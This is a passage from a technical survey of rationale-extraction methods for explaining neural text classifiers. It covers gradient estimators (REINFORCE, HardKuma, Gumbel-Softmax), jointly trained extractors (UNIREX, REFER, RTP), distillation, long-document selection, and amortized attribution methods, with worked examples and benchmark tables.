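The generator becomes less likely to draw masks that led to a high cost. Suppose a text has one word, which the generator selects with probability p = 0.5, and the cost is 0.2 with the word and 1.0 without it. The average cost is 0.2p + 1.0(1 − p) = 1 − 0.8p, so the true derivative is −0.8 and training should raise p. A draw that selects the word gives an estimate of 0.2 × (1/0.5) = 0.4, and a draw that omits it gives 1.0 × (−1/0.5) = −2.0. The two estimates average to −0.8, but half of the draws give a positive estimate, which would lower p.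 In a real review, training also has to identify which of 145 decisions were responsible for a single cost. A later section covers how much this noise makes training runs differ.

Bastings, Aziz and Titov (2019), in *Interpretable Neural Predictions with Differentiable Binary Variables*, replaced the yes-or-no draw with one that can also land in between. Their distribution, HardKuma, builds on the Kumaraswamy distribution, which produces numbers between 0 and 1 and has two shape parameters, a and b. The generator predicts a and b for each word, and a mask value h comes from a uniform random number u in three steps:

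1. k = (1 − (1 − u)^(1/b))^(1/a)
2. t = l + (r − l)k, with l slightly below 0 and r slightly above 1
3. h = min(1, max(0, t))

The second step stretches the range beyond 0 and 1, and the third sets values below 0 to exactly 0 and values above 1 to exactly 1. With a = b = 0.5, l = −0.1 and r = 1.1, a draw of u = 0.1 gives t = −0.06, which removes the word. A draw of u = 0.5 gives h = 0.575, and u = 0.9 gives t = 1.08, which keeps the word in full. About 16 per cent of draws give exactly 0, 21 per cent give exactly 1, and the rest fall in between.

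All the randomness is now in u, which doesn't depend on the generator. When h lies strictly between 0 and 1, it changes smoothly with a and b, so backpropagation can pass gradients through h to both. On a draw where a word's h is exactly 0 or 1, the prediction provides no gradient for that word, but other draws will provide one.

The probability that h = 0 also has a simple formula, so Bastings and colleagues could compute the expected length of the rationale exactly instead of counting words in a sample. They could therefore set a target share of words to select and have training adjust the weight of the penalty until the generator met the target. Lei and colleagues, by contrast, had to find fixed values of λ₁ and λ₂ that gave rationales of a reasonable length.

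Both groups tested their extractors on beer reviews in which the writer rates the look, smell and palate separately. The table gives the percentage of selected words that were in sentences annotators had linked to the relevant aspect. All the methods selected 13 or 14 per cent of the words for look and 7 per cent for smell and palate each.

| Method | Look | Smell | Palate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest attention weights | 80.6 | 88.4 | 65.3 |
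| REINFORCE, original | 96.3 | 95.1 | 80.2 |
| REINFORCE, reimplemented in 2019 | 94.8 | 95.1 | 80.5 |
| HardKuma | 98.1 | 96.8 | 89.8 |

The learned selections were clearly better than attention weights, and HardKuma's advantage was large only on palate. The test was lenient, since any word in the right sentence counted as correct. The models were also small recurrent networks, and it is unclear how well HardKuma suits BERT. *An Empirical Study on Explanations in Out-of-Domain Settings* (2022) used BERT for FRESH but a recurrent network for HardKuma, because the recurrent version performed at least as well as BERT variants even after tuning.

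HardKuma has a drawback for readers of the rationale, because it can partly mask a word. A mask value of 0.575, for example, scales down the word's embedding before it reaches the predictor. Bastings and colleagues count every word with a non-zero value as selected. This guarantees that the predictor received no other words, but the displayed words may have reached it at different strengths.

Straight-through Gumbel-Softmax keeps the selection strictly yes or no. The technique comes from Jang, Gu and Poole (2016), in *Categorical Reparameterization with Gumbel-Softmax*, who designed it for categorical choices in general. For each word the generator outputs two numbers, a₁ for "select" and a₀ for "leave out". The method adds random noise G₁ and G₀ from a Gumbel distribution and computes

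S = exp((a₁ + G₁)/τ) / [exp((a₁ + G₁)/τ) + exp((a₀ + G₀)/τ)]

In the forward pass, the word enters the rationale if S is above 0.5, which is equivalent to sampling from the generator's probabilities. In the backward pass, the method computes gradients as if the mask were S, which changes smoothly.

That substitution is an approximation whose accuracy depends on the temperature τ. Suppose that, after the noise, "select" leads by 1. At τ = 5, S is 0.55 although the mask is 1, so the gradient is computed for a selection far from the one the predictor received. At τ = 0.1, S is almost exactly 1, but its slope is about 0.0005, compared with 2.5 when the two options tie. Most draws then give the generator almost no gradient, and a few give it a large one. *Beyond ReinMax* (2026) states more generally that a smaller τ gives low bias but high variance. Users therefore often start with a high temperature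 and lower it during training.

*Learn from A Rationalist* (Dai and Goebel, 2026) describes Gumbel-Softmax as now a standard component of rationale extraction. That status reflects convenience more than direct comparison, since the paper's experiments don't test it against REINFORCE or HardKuma.

### Training beside a model that reads everything

A pipeline hides most of the text from the model that makes the prediction, which may lower accuracy. UNIREX, the framework of Chan and colleagues, keeps the full text and trains a task model, which classifies it, together with an extractor, which scores its tokens. In the Dual LM version, each has its own BERT-style encoder, the part of the network that turns words into context-dependent numbers. In the Shared LM version, one encoder feeds two small output layers, or heads, for the class and the token scores. Chan and colleagues expect the extractor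 to imitate people better with a separate encoder, because it has more capacity, but to be more faithful with a shared one, because it then has access to what the task model computed.

Training minimises a weighted sum of four losses:

L = L_task + α_c L_comp + α_s L_suff + α_p L_plaus

The first three use cross-entropy, CE, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the task model gives to the correct class. L_task is simply CE(x), the cross-entropy on the full text. With r as the rationale, the two faithfulness losses are

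L_comp = max(−m_c, CE(x) − CE(x without r)) + m_c

L_suff = max(−m_s, CE(r alone) − CE(x)) + m_s

The margins m_c and m_s determine when L_comp and L_suff reach their floor of zero. L_comp reaches zero once removing the rationale raises the cross-entropy by m_c. Without this margin, the task model could keep lowering its total loss by becoming ever more wrong about texts without their rationale. L_suff reaches zero only when the task model's cross-entropy is at least m_s lower on the rationale than on the full text.

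These losses differ from the evaluation metrics, comprehensiveness and sufficiency, in using the correct class instead of the predicted one. Chan and colleagues made this change because the predicted class keeps shifting during training.

The plausibility loss compares each token's score sₜ, here a probability, with the gold rationale g, where gₜ is 1 if annotators marked the token and 0 if they did not:

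L_plaus = −Σₜ [gₜ log sₜ + (1 − gₜ) log(1 − sₜ)]

This is ordinary binary cross-entropy, which is how Chan and colleagues describe their loss. But their printed formula contains only the first half, which alone would reward an extractor for giving every token a score of 1.

Suppose the cross-entropy is 0.2 on the full text, 1.0 without the rationale and 0.3 on the rationale alone. These correspond to probabilities of 0.82, 0.37 and 0.74, so if the prediction is correct, comprehensiveness is 0.45 and sufficiency is 0.08. Let the margins be m_c = 1 and m_s = 0.1, the plausibility loss 0.4, and every weight 0.5.

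- L_comp = max(−1, 0.2 − 1.0) + 1 = −0.8 + 1 = 0.2
- L_suff = max(−0.1, 0.3 − 0.2) + 0.1 = 0.1 + 0.1 = 0.2
- L = 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.6

In practice Chan and colleagues compute the two faithfulness losses for several rationale lengths and average them.

### Which loss trains which part

Not every term in the total loss trains both networks. UNIREX extracts a rationale by keeping the tokens with the top k per cent of scores, and this step blocks gradients just as a random draw does. For example, raising the score of "superb" from 0.80 to 0.81 leaves it in the top k per cent, so the faithfulness losses stay the same and their derivative with respect to that score is zero.

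In the Dual LM version, the extractor therefore learns only from the gold rationales. In the worked example, 0.4 of the 0.6 total trains the task model and the remaining 0.2 trains the extractor. The table shows where the gradients go and includes REFER, a later system that changes this arrangement.

| Part | Task loss | Faithfulness losses | Plausibility loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dual LM, task model | Yes | Yes | No |
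| Dual LM, extractor | No | No | Yes |
| Shared LM, encoder | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Shared LM, task head | Yes | Yes | No |
| Shared LM, extractor head | No | No | Yes |
| REFER, task model | Yes | Yes | No |
| REFER, extractor | No | Yes | Yes |

Optimizing a Dual LM extractor for faithfulness makes the explanation faithful by changing the task model to match it. Suppose the task model classifies a review mainly by the word "but", while annotators marked "acting is superb". The faithfulness losses push the task model to rely on "acting is superb" rather than teaching the extractor to mark "but". This is useful for someone who is building a new classifier and wants it to reason from the words people would choose, but not for someone who has to explain a classifier that is already deployed, since the explanation would describe a different model.

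The Shared LM version weakens the separation because the faithfulness losses now change the encoder that the extractor's head reads from, which changes the scores too. Chan and colleagues call this a simple way to approximate end-to-end training. The approximation is loose because the gradient still doesn't pass through the selection. The gradient carries information about how the encoder should represent the reduced texts, but not about which tokens would have made a better rationale.

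### Making the top-k step differentiable

Ghasemi Madani and Minervini (2023), in *REFER*, kept two separate networks and most of the UNIREX losses, but sent the faithfulness gradient through the selection. Their method compares two selections. One uses the current scores s, and the other uses scores that have moved in the direction that should reduce the loss. Write r(·) for the top-k function, ε for random noise and ∇ᵣL for the gradient of the loss with respect to the mask. The estimate is then

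∇ₛL ≈ r(s + ε) − r(s − λ∇ᵣL + ε)

(Ghasemi Madani and Minervini print a plus sign before λ, which would move the scores the wrong way if λ is positive.)

For example, suppose the extractor keeps the top two tokens of the invented review, "superb" at 0.80 and "but" at 0.35, and leaves out "acting", which is third at 0.30. Suppose also that ∇ᵣL is −0.1 for "superb", +0.2 for "but", −0.3 for "acting" and zero for the other words, so including "but" raises the loss and including "acting" would lower it. With λ = 1 and no noise, the shifted scores are 0.90, 0.15 and 0.60, and the top two become "superb" and "acting". Subtracting the new selection from the old one gives 0 for "superb", +1 for "but" and −1 for "acting". A step of gradient descent then lowers the score of "but" and raises that of "acting". The version in REFER chooses λ automatically.

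The introduction to *REFER* describes the selected words as the task model's input for the prediction, but the task loss uses the full text. Based on the formulas, REFER belongs with UNIREX rather than with the pipelines.

Ghasemi Madani and Minervini tested REFER on e-SNLI, a set of sentence pairs in which the task is to decide whether the second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. They used a composite score from Chan and colleagues, which rescales each metric so that the worst method in the comparison gets 0 and the best gets 1, then averages over faithfulness, plausibility and task performance. REFER scored 0.96, against 0.84 for UNIREX with a shared encoder and 0.83 with separate ones. Most of the gain came from faithfulness, where REFER scored 0.88 and the two versions of UNIREX scored 0.57 and 0.55. Since these scores depend on which methods are included,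 they can't be compared with composite scores from other papers. On CoS-E, a commonsense question-answering dataset, REFER led earlier methods by only about 3 per cent.

In raw numbers, training with the explanation losses improved sufficiency from 0.205 to 0.059 and comprehensiveness from 0.243 to 0.329, while accuracy barely changed, from 90.47 to 90.33 per cent. Without further training, sufficiency also improved from 0.206 to 0.109 on MNLI, a set of sentence pairs from a wider range of texts. Agreement with people transferred less well. The area under the precision-recall curve was 0.869 on e-SNLI but 0.445 on 50 MNLI pairs that Ghasemi Madani and Minervini annotated themselves.

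The extractor's results were weakest when the task model was wrong, which is when explanations are most needed. Sufficiency was 0.049 when the model was right and 0.157 when it was wrong. For wrong predictions, the extractor still marked roughly the words that annotators had marked, with a token F1 of 0.70, but those words accounted less well for the model's answer. Gold rationales support the correct label, so training on them does little to teach an extractor which words lead to a wrong prediction.

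### The case for an extractor with parameters

Chan and colleagues start from their objection that training can't improve a fixed formula. A developer can train the task model to suit the formula, but the formula itself stays the same. If the extractor has parameters, the developer can train it for both faithfulness and plausibility while training the task model for accuracy, and can use the loss weights to set how much each aim counts. A hospital that needs explanations its doctors can read might raise the plausibility weight, α_p, while a team looking for faults in a model might set it to zero.

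They also argue that marking the words a person would mark is itself a difficult language task. Someone who highlights evidence in a review has to understand negation and sarcasm, and recognize which sentences only retell the plot. A gradient formula captures that knowledge only to the extent that it shows in the task model's gradients. A pre-trained language model already has much of it and can learn the rest from examples. Chan and colleagues report far better agreement with gold rationales when they trained for it, and a later section gives those results.

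Learned extractors are also faster. Deletion and Integrated Gradients run the task model many times for every text, while a learned extractor needs only one forward pass of the task model, plus one pass of its own encoder in the Dual LM version. This speed matters most for a service that explains every prediction it makes.

The best-known argument for learned extractors is conditional. Chan and colleagues recommend a learned extractor if the user wants both faithfulness and plausibility and has at least some gold rationales. Otherwise, they suggest using a heuristic extractor within UNIREX. Many practical cases do not meet the conditions for a learned extractor.

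Another weakness of the default design is that Chan and colleagues' extractor takes only the text as input, whereas the extractor defined earlier also takes the task model and the predicted class. Once trained, a Dual LM extractor therefore gives a review the same scores even when two task models classify it differently. It is linked to a particular task model only because the two were trained together.

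### Self-training a single model

*Rationalizing Transformer Predictions via End-To-End Differentiable Self-Training* (Brinner and Zarrieß, 2025), from the team behind MaRC, proposes a design that needs no gold rationales and still gives each class its own scores. It starts from a three-network pipeline in which a selector chooses words, a predictor classifies from those words, and a complement predictor tries to classify from the rest. The selector is trained to help the predictor and to make the complement predictor fail, so it has to find all the evidence, not just enough for the predictor to classify the text.

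Their system, the rationalized transformer predictor or RTP, uses one model for all three jobs:

1. The model reads the full text and outputs both the class probabilities and, for each class, a mask value between 0 and 1 for every token. As in MaRC, each value also influences its neighbours, which favours unbroken passages.
2. For each correct class, the mask produces the same two blended texts as in MaRC, one that keeps the rationale and one that removes it.
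3. The same model classifies both blended texts. The mask earns a low loss if the first still leads to the correct class and the second leaves that class with a probability below a small value α.

If α were 0.1 and the text without its rationale still had a probability of 0.35, the second loss would be 0.25. Because the masks are continuous, training needs no random sampling or top-k selection, and ordinary backpropagation works throughout.

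Brinner and Zarrieß update the classifier only through the pass that produced the masks, so it is not trained to do well on the blended texts. In a pipeline, the predictor adapts to the words the selector passes to it, and in extreme cases the choice of words can itself encode the answer. In the RTP, the classifier trains on complete texts, and the masks have to explain its predictions on them.

The table compares the RTP with other methods on film reviews. Lower sufficiency is better, and the last column gives the area under the precision-recall curve, measured against gold rationales.

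| Method | Classification F1 | Sufficiency | Comprehensiveness | Gold agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients, post hoc | 0.965 | 0.049 | 0.484 | 0.376 |
| Shapley sampling, post hoc | 0.965 | −0.029 | 0.827 | 0.442 |
| Two-network pipeline | 0.930 | −0.024 | 0.210 | 0.516 |
| Three-network pipeline | 0.955 | 0.003 | 0.354 | 0.458 |
| RTP | 0.975 | −0.029 | 0.851 | 0.567 |

The two-network pipeline, which follows Lei and colleagues, produced rationales that were almost as sufficient as any other method's, but their comprehensiveness was no better than the 0.238 of random scores. A guarantee of sufficiency is therefore not enough. The RTP matched Shapley sampling on sufficiency and slightly exceeded it on comprehensiveness. It also produces its rationale in the same pass as the prediction, while Shapley sampling needs hundreds of passes.

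On a harder dataset of 954 scientific abstracts about invasive species, the RTP again had the best comprehensiveness, at 0.697 compared with 0.587 for Shapley sampling. Its sufficiency was worse, at 0.088 compared with −0.012 for Shapley sampling and 0.030 for Integrated Gradients. The pipelines lost accuracy on this task, with classification F1 scores between 0.618 and 0.753, while the RTP scored 0.777 and a standard classifier scored 0.776.

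These are the strongest results for a learned extractor without gold rationales. However, the RTP's training objective closely resembles the two faithfulness metrics, so a good score partly shows that training worked. The masks can also affect the classifier, despite the claim that they don't, because both outputs come from the same network and the mask losses change its shared parameters. Classification didn't suffer in these experiments, but the RTP still explains a classifier that was trained along with it. Brinner and Zarrieß also report that training takes more computation, since it requires extra passes and the masks take longer to converge than the classifier.

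### Learning rationales from a teacher

Dai and Goebel address a difficulty in the generator-predictor pipeline that better gradients alone do not remove. The generator needs a competent predictor to learn which words matter, and the predictor needs good selections to become competent. They call this a "chicken and egg" problem and argue that it is worse for small networks. Their method, REKD, trains a large pipeline first and then uses it to teach a small one.

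The student uses straight-through Gumbel-Softmax and is trained with the usual pipeline losses, which are the prediction error and a penalty on the squared difference between the actual and desired number of selected tokens. Two imitation losses measure how far its selection probabilities for each token and its class probabilities are from the teacher's. The temperature controls both the sampling and the imitation, and it falls from 5 to 0.1 during training, so the student learns the teacher's rough preferences first and firm yes-or-no choices later.

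Dai and Goebel tested this on IMDB film reviews, cut or padded to 256 tokens, with pipelines that selected about 10 per cent of the tokens. The teacher was BERT Base and the students were two smaller versions. The figures are accuracies averaged over ten runs.

| Model | Full text | Pipeline alone | Pipeline with teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT Base | 0.914 | 0.912 | (teacher) |
| BERT Small | 0.889 | 0.881 | 0.906 |
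| BERT Mini | 0.877 | 0.863 | 0.892 |

The largest model lost very little from reading only a tenth of the review, and smaller models lost more, which fits the argument. Students trained with a teacher did better than classifiers of the same size that read the whole text. Dai and Goebel suggest that the teacher's rationales contain predictive patterns those classifiers had missed. But the comparison is uneven because the full-text classifiers had no teacher, and ordinary distillation of predictions might have helped them too.

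Accuracy at a fixed rationale length is the only measure of quality in these experiments. Dai and Goebel defend this choice by arguing that if a model has learned to predict cancer from a hospital's name, a rationale that shows the name is a good one, even though no doctor would have marked it. This is a sound objection to gold rationales. But high accuracy doesn't prove that a rationale is informative either, because the generator may learn to encode the label in its choice of words and the predictor may learn to decode it, a risk Dai and Goebel acknowledge.

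### Selecting passages from long documents

All the systems described so far select words from texts that fit into one pass of the model. In *MIL-BERT*, Cadigan, Freitag and Yeh (2026) select whole passages from documents of almost any length, the longest of which had 882,343 tokens. They assume that a few passages carry the evidence. For instance, a long story needs a warning about violence if one scene is violent.

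MIL-BERT usually cuts a document into overlapping windows of 256 tokens and encodes each with RoBERTa, a close relative of BERT. In the simplest version, a linear layer scores every window for every class, and each class takes the score of its highest-scoring window. Only those windows affect the gradient, so Cadigan and colleagues save memory by running the model in two passes. The first pass scores all the windows without storing what gradients would require and selects the highest-scoring ones. The second processes only the selected windows, with gradients. Memory use then depends on the number of selected windows rather than document length, although computing time still grows with length. A Gumbel-Softmax step lets more elaborate classifiers use the selected windows too.

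The results depend on whether the evidence is local. MIL-BERT beat the earlier systems at detecting the need for warnings in stories (macro F1 of 0.37 against 0.352) and at inferring celebrities' gender (0.783 against 0.726) and occupation (0.549 against 0.515) from their tweets. It did worse on their age and level of fame, where Cadigan and colleagues suspect that no single passage is decisive. On a benchmark of four long-document tasks, it came first in one. On European Union legislation, it reached a micro F1 of 69.2, while BERT with randomly chosen extra passages reached 73.2.

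Cadigan and colleagues claim an explanatory guarantee because the selected windows are the ones that produce the score. Reducing a book-length text to a few passages helps someone who has to check a decision about it. However, the guarantee applies only to whole windows and does not identify which of up to 256 tokens in a window mattered. To find those tokens, the researchers apply a version of Integrated Gradients to the selector's score. In one excerpt that the model classified as left-leaning, the phrase "fossil fuel industry" contributed most.

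## Combinations of heuristic and learned extraction

MIL-BERT applies a heuristic to the output of a learned selector, but other researchers combine the two kinds of extractor more closely. They use heuristic scores to choose the words that a pipeline's predictor reads, train a fast model to reproduce the scores, or keep the heuristic and train the task model to suit it. Each design fixes a weakness, but the heuristic's errors still reduce accuracy in one design and produce wrong explanations in another.

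### Heuristic scores inside a pipeline

A jointly trained pipeline guarantees that the predictor receives only the rationale, but its generator has to learn from a very noisy signal. FRESH, the pipeline of Jain and colleagues, keeps this guarantee without joint training. An ordinary classifier, called the support model, scores the tokens, and the predictor trains separately on the words selected using those scores. If the support model gave "superb" a low score, the predictor would never receive the word, and its mistakes could not correct the selection.

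Jain and colleagues tried scoring words by gradients and by attention, using BERT and two similar models. BERT puts a special token at the start of every text and classifies the text using what it computes at that position. A word's attention score is the weight it receives from this token in the next-to-last layer, averaged over the layer's attention heads, each of which has its own attention weights.

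The table gives macro F1 (the F1 score averaged over classes) for top-k rationales, with the scores from the worst and best random seeds in brackets. SST contains single sentences from film reviews, and Movies contains whole reviews. The AGNews task is to classify news articles by topic, and the Evidence Inference task is to identify what effect a medical trial reported.

| Dataset and share of text kept | Full text | FRESH, attention | FRESH, gradient | Lei and colleagues | HardKuma |
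|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST, 20% | 0.90 | 0.81 (0.80–0.82) | 0.68 (0.67–0.70) | 0.74 (0.47–0.84) | 0.59 (0.58–0.61) |
| AGNews, 20% | 0.94 | 0.91 (0.90–0.91) | 0.86 (0.85–0.86) | 0.92 (0.90–0.92) | 0.72 (0.19–0.80) |
| Evidence Inference, 10% | 0.73 | 0.66 (0.64–0.70) | 0.62 (0.61–0.64) | 0.47 (0.38–0.53) | 0.50 (0.38–0.60) |
| Movies, 30% | 0.95 | 0.94 (0.93–0.95) | 0.93 (0.92–0.94) | 0.87 (0.80–0.91) | Not reported |
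| MultiRC, 20% | 0.68 | 0.63 (0.62–0.64) | 0.66 (0.65–0.67) | 0.64 (0.61–0.65) | 0.44 (0.30–0.55) |

(The 0.72 for HardKuma on AGNews can't be the mean of a handful of runs if one run scored 0.19 and none scored above 0.80. It may be a median.)

FRESH's better score beat the jointly trained pipelines on every dataset except AGNews, where it was about level with Lei and colleagues' method. Scores also varied widely between seeds. On SST, Lei and colleagues' method reached 0.84 with its best seed, higher than any FRESH run, and 0.47 with its worst, which is no better than guessing. The version that selects contiguous spans averaged 0.71 and ranged from 0.49 to 0.83. So joint training can find better selections than attention does, but a single run may fail completely. FRESH's scores varied too, ranging from 0.59 to 0.73 on Evidence Inference when it used contiguous spans chosen by attention.

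FRESH's performance depended heavily on the choice of score. On SST, switching from attention to gradients lowered its performance by 13 points, to below the average of Lei and colleagues' method, but on MultiRC gradients did better. Users can't know in advance which score will work better, but they can try several and compare the predictors on validation data.

The comparison somewhat disadvantages the older pipelines. Jain and colleagues rebuilt them on BERT but trained only its top two layers, and they suggest that removing words by setting their embeddings to zero, as HardKuma does, may work badly in that setting. Both pipelines also tended to select either the whole text or nothing, so the researchers cut every selection to the required length before passing it to the predictor. However, they made 20 attempts per dataset to find good penalty weights for Lei and colleagues' method, and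 had to search again whenever the target length changed. FRESH has no such weights to tune, but it requires training an extra model.

Jain and colleagues also tried sharing the word budget across a whole dataset, so that some texts could have longer rationales than others. They report no significant difference from a fixed share per text. That holds for top-k selection, but in their own tests contiguous spans did 2 to 4 points worse with a shared budget on AGNews and Movies.

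FRESH can also include a learned extractor. In one variant, a BERT-based extractor learned to predict which words the heuristic had chosen, and then replaced the cutting rule. This didn't improve the results, which is unsurprising because its training labels contained only information already in the heuristic scores. A trained extractor can also learn from human-marked words, which Jain and colleagues added for up to 100 per cent of the training examples. This improved performance slightly on Evidence Inference but not on MultiRC. With the same labels, Lei and colleagues' pipeline improved considerably more on Evidence Inference, though its results still varied between runs, and it also didn't improve on MultiRC.

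FRESH therefore has the pipelines' guarantee and their loss of accuracy, but trains more steadily, as the heuristics do. A poor heuristic score makes the predictor less accurate but doesn't break the guarantee. The good results with attention show that it finds words from which another classifier can predict the label. They don't show that the support model used those words, so they don't answer Bastings and Filippova's objection to attention.

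### Training a model to reproduce the scores

Amortization does most of a slow heuristic's computation in advance. A developer runs the heuristic on a set of training texts, then trains a model to predict its scores in one pass.

L2E, which Situ and colleagues published in 2021, is a simple combination of heuristic and learned extraction. As Chan and colleagues describe it, the developer trains a task model, runs an attribution algorithm on it, and trains a second language model to output similar rationales. (The paper's full title begins with *Learning to Explain*, but the 2018 paper of that name describes a different method.) L2E doesn't change the task model and needs no gold rationales, so it avoids two drawbacks of UNIREX's Dual LM extractor. But its rationales can only be about as good as the attribution scores it imitates.

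Random errors in those scores can average out during training, but systematic errors remain, because a model trained with squared error learns the average score for similar inputs. Suppose the exact score of "superb" is 0.5, and a sampling method gives it 0.3 in half of the training reviews and 0.7 in the other half. The trained model can learn 0.5, which is more accurate than either sample. In the earlier two-word example, IG with three steps gave each word 1/3 instead of 0.5. It would make the same error every time, so the trained model would learn 1/3. Such systematic errors matter for Chan and colleagues' tests of L2E, which used three-step IG as the teacher.

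### Amortized Shapley values for text

Random error is a serious problem for sampled Shapley values. In *Efficient Shapley Values Estimation by Amortization for Text Classification*, Yang, Yin and colleagues (2023) measured it with BERT classifiers for Yelp restaurant reviews and MNLI sentence pairs. They mainly studied KernelSHAP, which masks random sets of words, records the model's output each time, and fits a linear regression whose coefficients estimate the Shapley values. They explained 500 texts from each dataset with five random seeds and compared the word rankings.

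The next table gives their results on Yelp. Agreement is Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 for identical rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones. The reference scores come from Shapley sampling with 25 random orders, since exact values are infeasible to compute.

| Method | Agreement between runs | Agreement with the reference | Seconds per review |
|---|---|---|---|
| KernelSHAP, 200 masked texts | 0.16 | 0.24 | 3.47 |
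| KernelSHAP, 2,000 masked texts | 0.37 | 0.51 | 33.40 |
| KernelSHAP, 8,000 masked texts | 0.63 | 0.70 | 123.29 |
| Shapley sampling, 25 orders | 0.84 | 0.84 | 183.72 |
| Trained model | 0.76 | 0.61 | Under 0.05 |

With 200 masked texts, a common choice, two runs shared on average only 1.09 of their top five words, so rerunning the explanation would give a mostly different rationale for the same prediction. Agreement was lower for longer texts. Yang and colleagues suggest this is because single words and short phrases can strongly affect the label, and any given phrase is less likely to appear in the sample as the text grows.

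Their trained model is a BERT encoder with one linear layer on top. If eᵢ is the encoder's output for token i, the predicted score is

sᵢ = W · eᵢ + b

and training minimises the squared difference from the reference score. Yang and colleagues used reference scores for 25,000 Yelp reviews and 9,815 MNLI pairs, although about 5,000 Yelp reviews were enough for good performance.

On Yelp, the trained model ranked words more like the reference than KernelSHAP did with 2,000 masked texts, and took a small fraction of the time. It was less accurate than that version of KernelSHAP only on MNLI, where its correlation was 0.42 and KernelSHAP's was 0.60, although the paper's text describes it as the less accurate method. The trained model always gives the same scores for the same text, so its 0.76 in the table is the agreement between models from separate training runs. That agreement fell to 0.40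 when each run used a different tenth of the data, so explanations may change when a developer retrains the explainer on little data.

Yang and colleagues also adapted FastSHAP, an earlier amortization method for images and tables. GPU memory limited it to 32 masked texts per example, and its correlation with the reference was only 0.18 on Yelp and 0.23 on MNLI. So enough noise in the training signal does harm in practice, even if it would average out with unlimited data.

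Yang and colleagues also measured faithfulness by masking the top-ranked words and recording the drop in the classifier's accuracy. The trained model did better than KernelSHAP with 200 masked texts but worse than the methods that require more computation. It also transferred fairly well to other data. After training on Yelp, it reached a correlation of about 0.50 on film-review sentences, compared with 0.46 for KernelSHAP with 100 masked texts. Still, they advise against using it on a new kind of text without checking the explanations first.

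Shapley sampling can start from the trained model's scores and add a few random orders, a method Yang and colleagues call local adaption. On Yelp, adding two orders raised the correlation from 0.61 to 0.64, while two orders alone gave 0.52. With five orders the advantage was small, at 0.71 against 0.69. The gain comes mainly from words that are too rare for the trained model to have learned about, and it requires extra runs of the task model.

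### Finding the explanations that went wrong

An explainer with a high average correlation can still produce some very bad explanations. Monteiro Paes, Wei and Calmon (2024), in *Selective Explanations*, give the example of a lukewarm pizza review that a classifier called negative. The trained explainer missed "not amazing", which was a reason according to scores that take more computation to produce, and wrongly marked "Better than". Their method tries to detect such cases and use extra computation on them.

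They propose two ways to estimate how unreliable an explanation is. One is to train the explainer 20 times with different seeds and measure how much the scores for a text vary:

uncertainty(x) = average over tokens i of Var(sᵢ¹, sᵢ², ..., sᵢ²⁰)

The other is to train another small network to predict the squared difference between the explainer's scores and sampled Shapley values. The user chooses what share of texts should keep their low-compute explanation, and the method uses calibration data to set the threshold to match that share.

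A flagged text doesn't simply get a new explanation. Monteiro Paes and colleagues compute sampled scores m for it and mix them with the trained explainer's scores a:

final scores = λa + (1 − λ)m

They group texts by uncertainty and choose λ for each group using a further set of sampled scores m′ as the target. The best value, with sums over the calibration texts in the group, is

λ = Σ (m − m′) · (m − a) / Σ ‖m − a‖²

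For example, a group might contain a single text of two words, with a = (0.2, 0.4), m = (0.8, 0.0) and m′ = (0.6, 0.2). The numerator is 0.2 × 0.6 + (−0.2) × (−0.4) = 0.20 and the denominator is 0.36 + 0.16 = 0.52, so λ is about 0.38. The mixed scores are about (0.57, 0.15). Their total squared distance from the target m′ is about 0.003, compared with 0.08 for the sampled scores m and 0.20 for the trained scores a. The gain is smaller when a group has many texts, because the same λ applies to all of them.

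Monteiro Paes and colleagues tested this on Yelp reviews with a BERT classifier and on Toxigen, a dataset of toxic and harmless statements, with a RoBERTa classifier. The explainer used Yang and colleagues' design but learned from only 12 sampled orders per text. Keeping only the half of the texts with the lowest uncertainty reduced the mean squared error from 0.11 to 0.07 on Yelp and from 0.032 to 0.007 on Toxigen. On both datasets, the network that predicts the error identified the bad explanations almost as well as an oracle with access to the computationally intensive scores.

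Mixing was also safer than replacement. On Toxigen, the sampled scores were worse than the trained ones, so replacing flagged explanations increased the error, while mixing reduced it. But these results are measured by squared error, which Yang and colleagues had found to be a poor guide to rankings. In their Yelp experiments, two KernelSHAP runs with 25 masked texts had a squared difference that rounded to zero and a rank correlation of just 0.04. The ranking matters more because a rationale usually consists of the top-ranked words. Monteiro Paes and colleagues report that mixing and replacement gave about the same rank correlation, so the detector is probably the more useful part of their method for extracting rationales.

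The detector finds gaps between the trained explainer and its teacher. If Shapley values are the wrong explanation for a prediction, for instance because masking words produced text unlike anything the classifier had seen, the explainer may reproduce them perfectly and the detector will not flag the result. Monteiro Paes and colleagues tested only Shapley values, though they argue that the method suits any heuristic that has both a trained and a sampled version.

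### Learning how much each attention head matters

The explainers in the last two sections learned from classifiers descended from BERT. *Learning to Attribute with Attention* (Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry, 2025) extended amortization to language models that generate text. Its method, AT2, scores parts of a prompt, called sources, by how much they influenced a sentence the model wrote. A source can be a single token or a whole sentence. AT2 can also score the intermediate reasoning that some models write before they answer.

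AT2 learns from ablations, which test what happens when part of the input is removed. The standard method of using ablations fits a separate regression for each response. It removes each source with probability one half, records the probability of the model still writing the same response, and repeats this 32 to 256 times. It then fits a linear regression to predict the recorded probabilities from which sources remained. Each source's coefficient is its score.

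The earlier two-word model, f = min(1, x₁ + x₂), shows how this differs from deleting one word at a time. The output is 0 when both words are removed and 1 in the other three cases. An ordinary regression on these four cases gives each word a coefficient of 0.5, as IG and Shapley values do, whereas deletion gives each word 0. But the regression can't capture the fact that either word alone is enough. It predicts 0.75 when one word remains, although the true output is 1.

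Regression coefficients for one response are useless for the next, so every new response needs its own ablations. Cohen-Wang and colleagues instead learn one coefficient θₕ for each attention head h in the model and compute

score of source s = Σₕ θₕ Aₕ(s)

where Aₕ(s) is the attention that head h gives to the tokens of s, averaged over the tokens of the response. Averaging attention over all heads is the special case in which every θₕ is equal, and AT2 starts its training there.

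Learning the coefficients helps because heads attend to different parts of the text. When Phi-3.5-mini answered a question about the shortest field goal in a football match, one head attended to the three distances in the report, while others attended to unrelated words. Suppose there are two heads and two sources, A and B. The first head gives A a weight of 0.6 and B 0.1, and the second gives A 0.1 and B 0.7. A plain average ranks B first, at 0.40 against 0.35. If ablations show that removing A changes the response but removing B does not, training will give the first head a larger coefficient. With coefficients of 0.9 and 0.1, A scores 0.55 and B 0.16.

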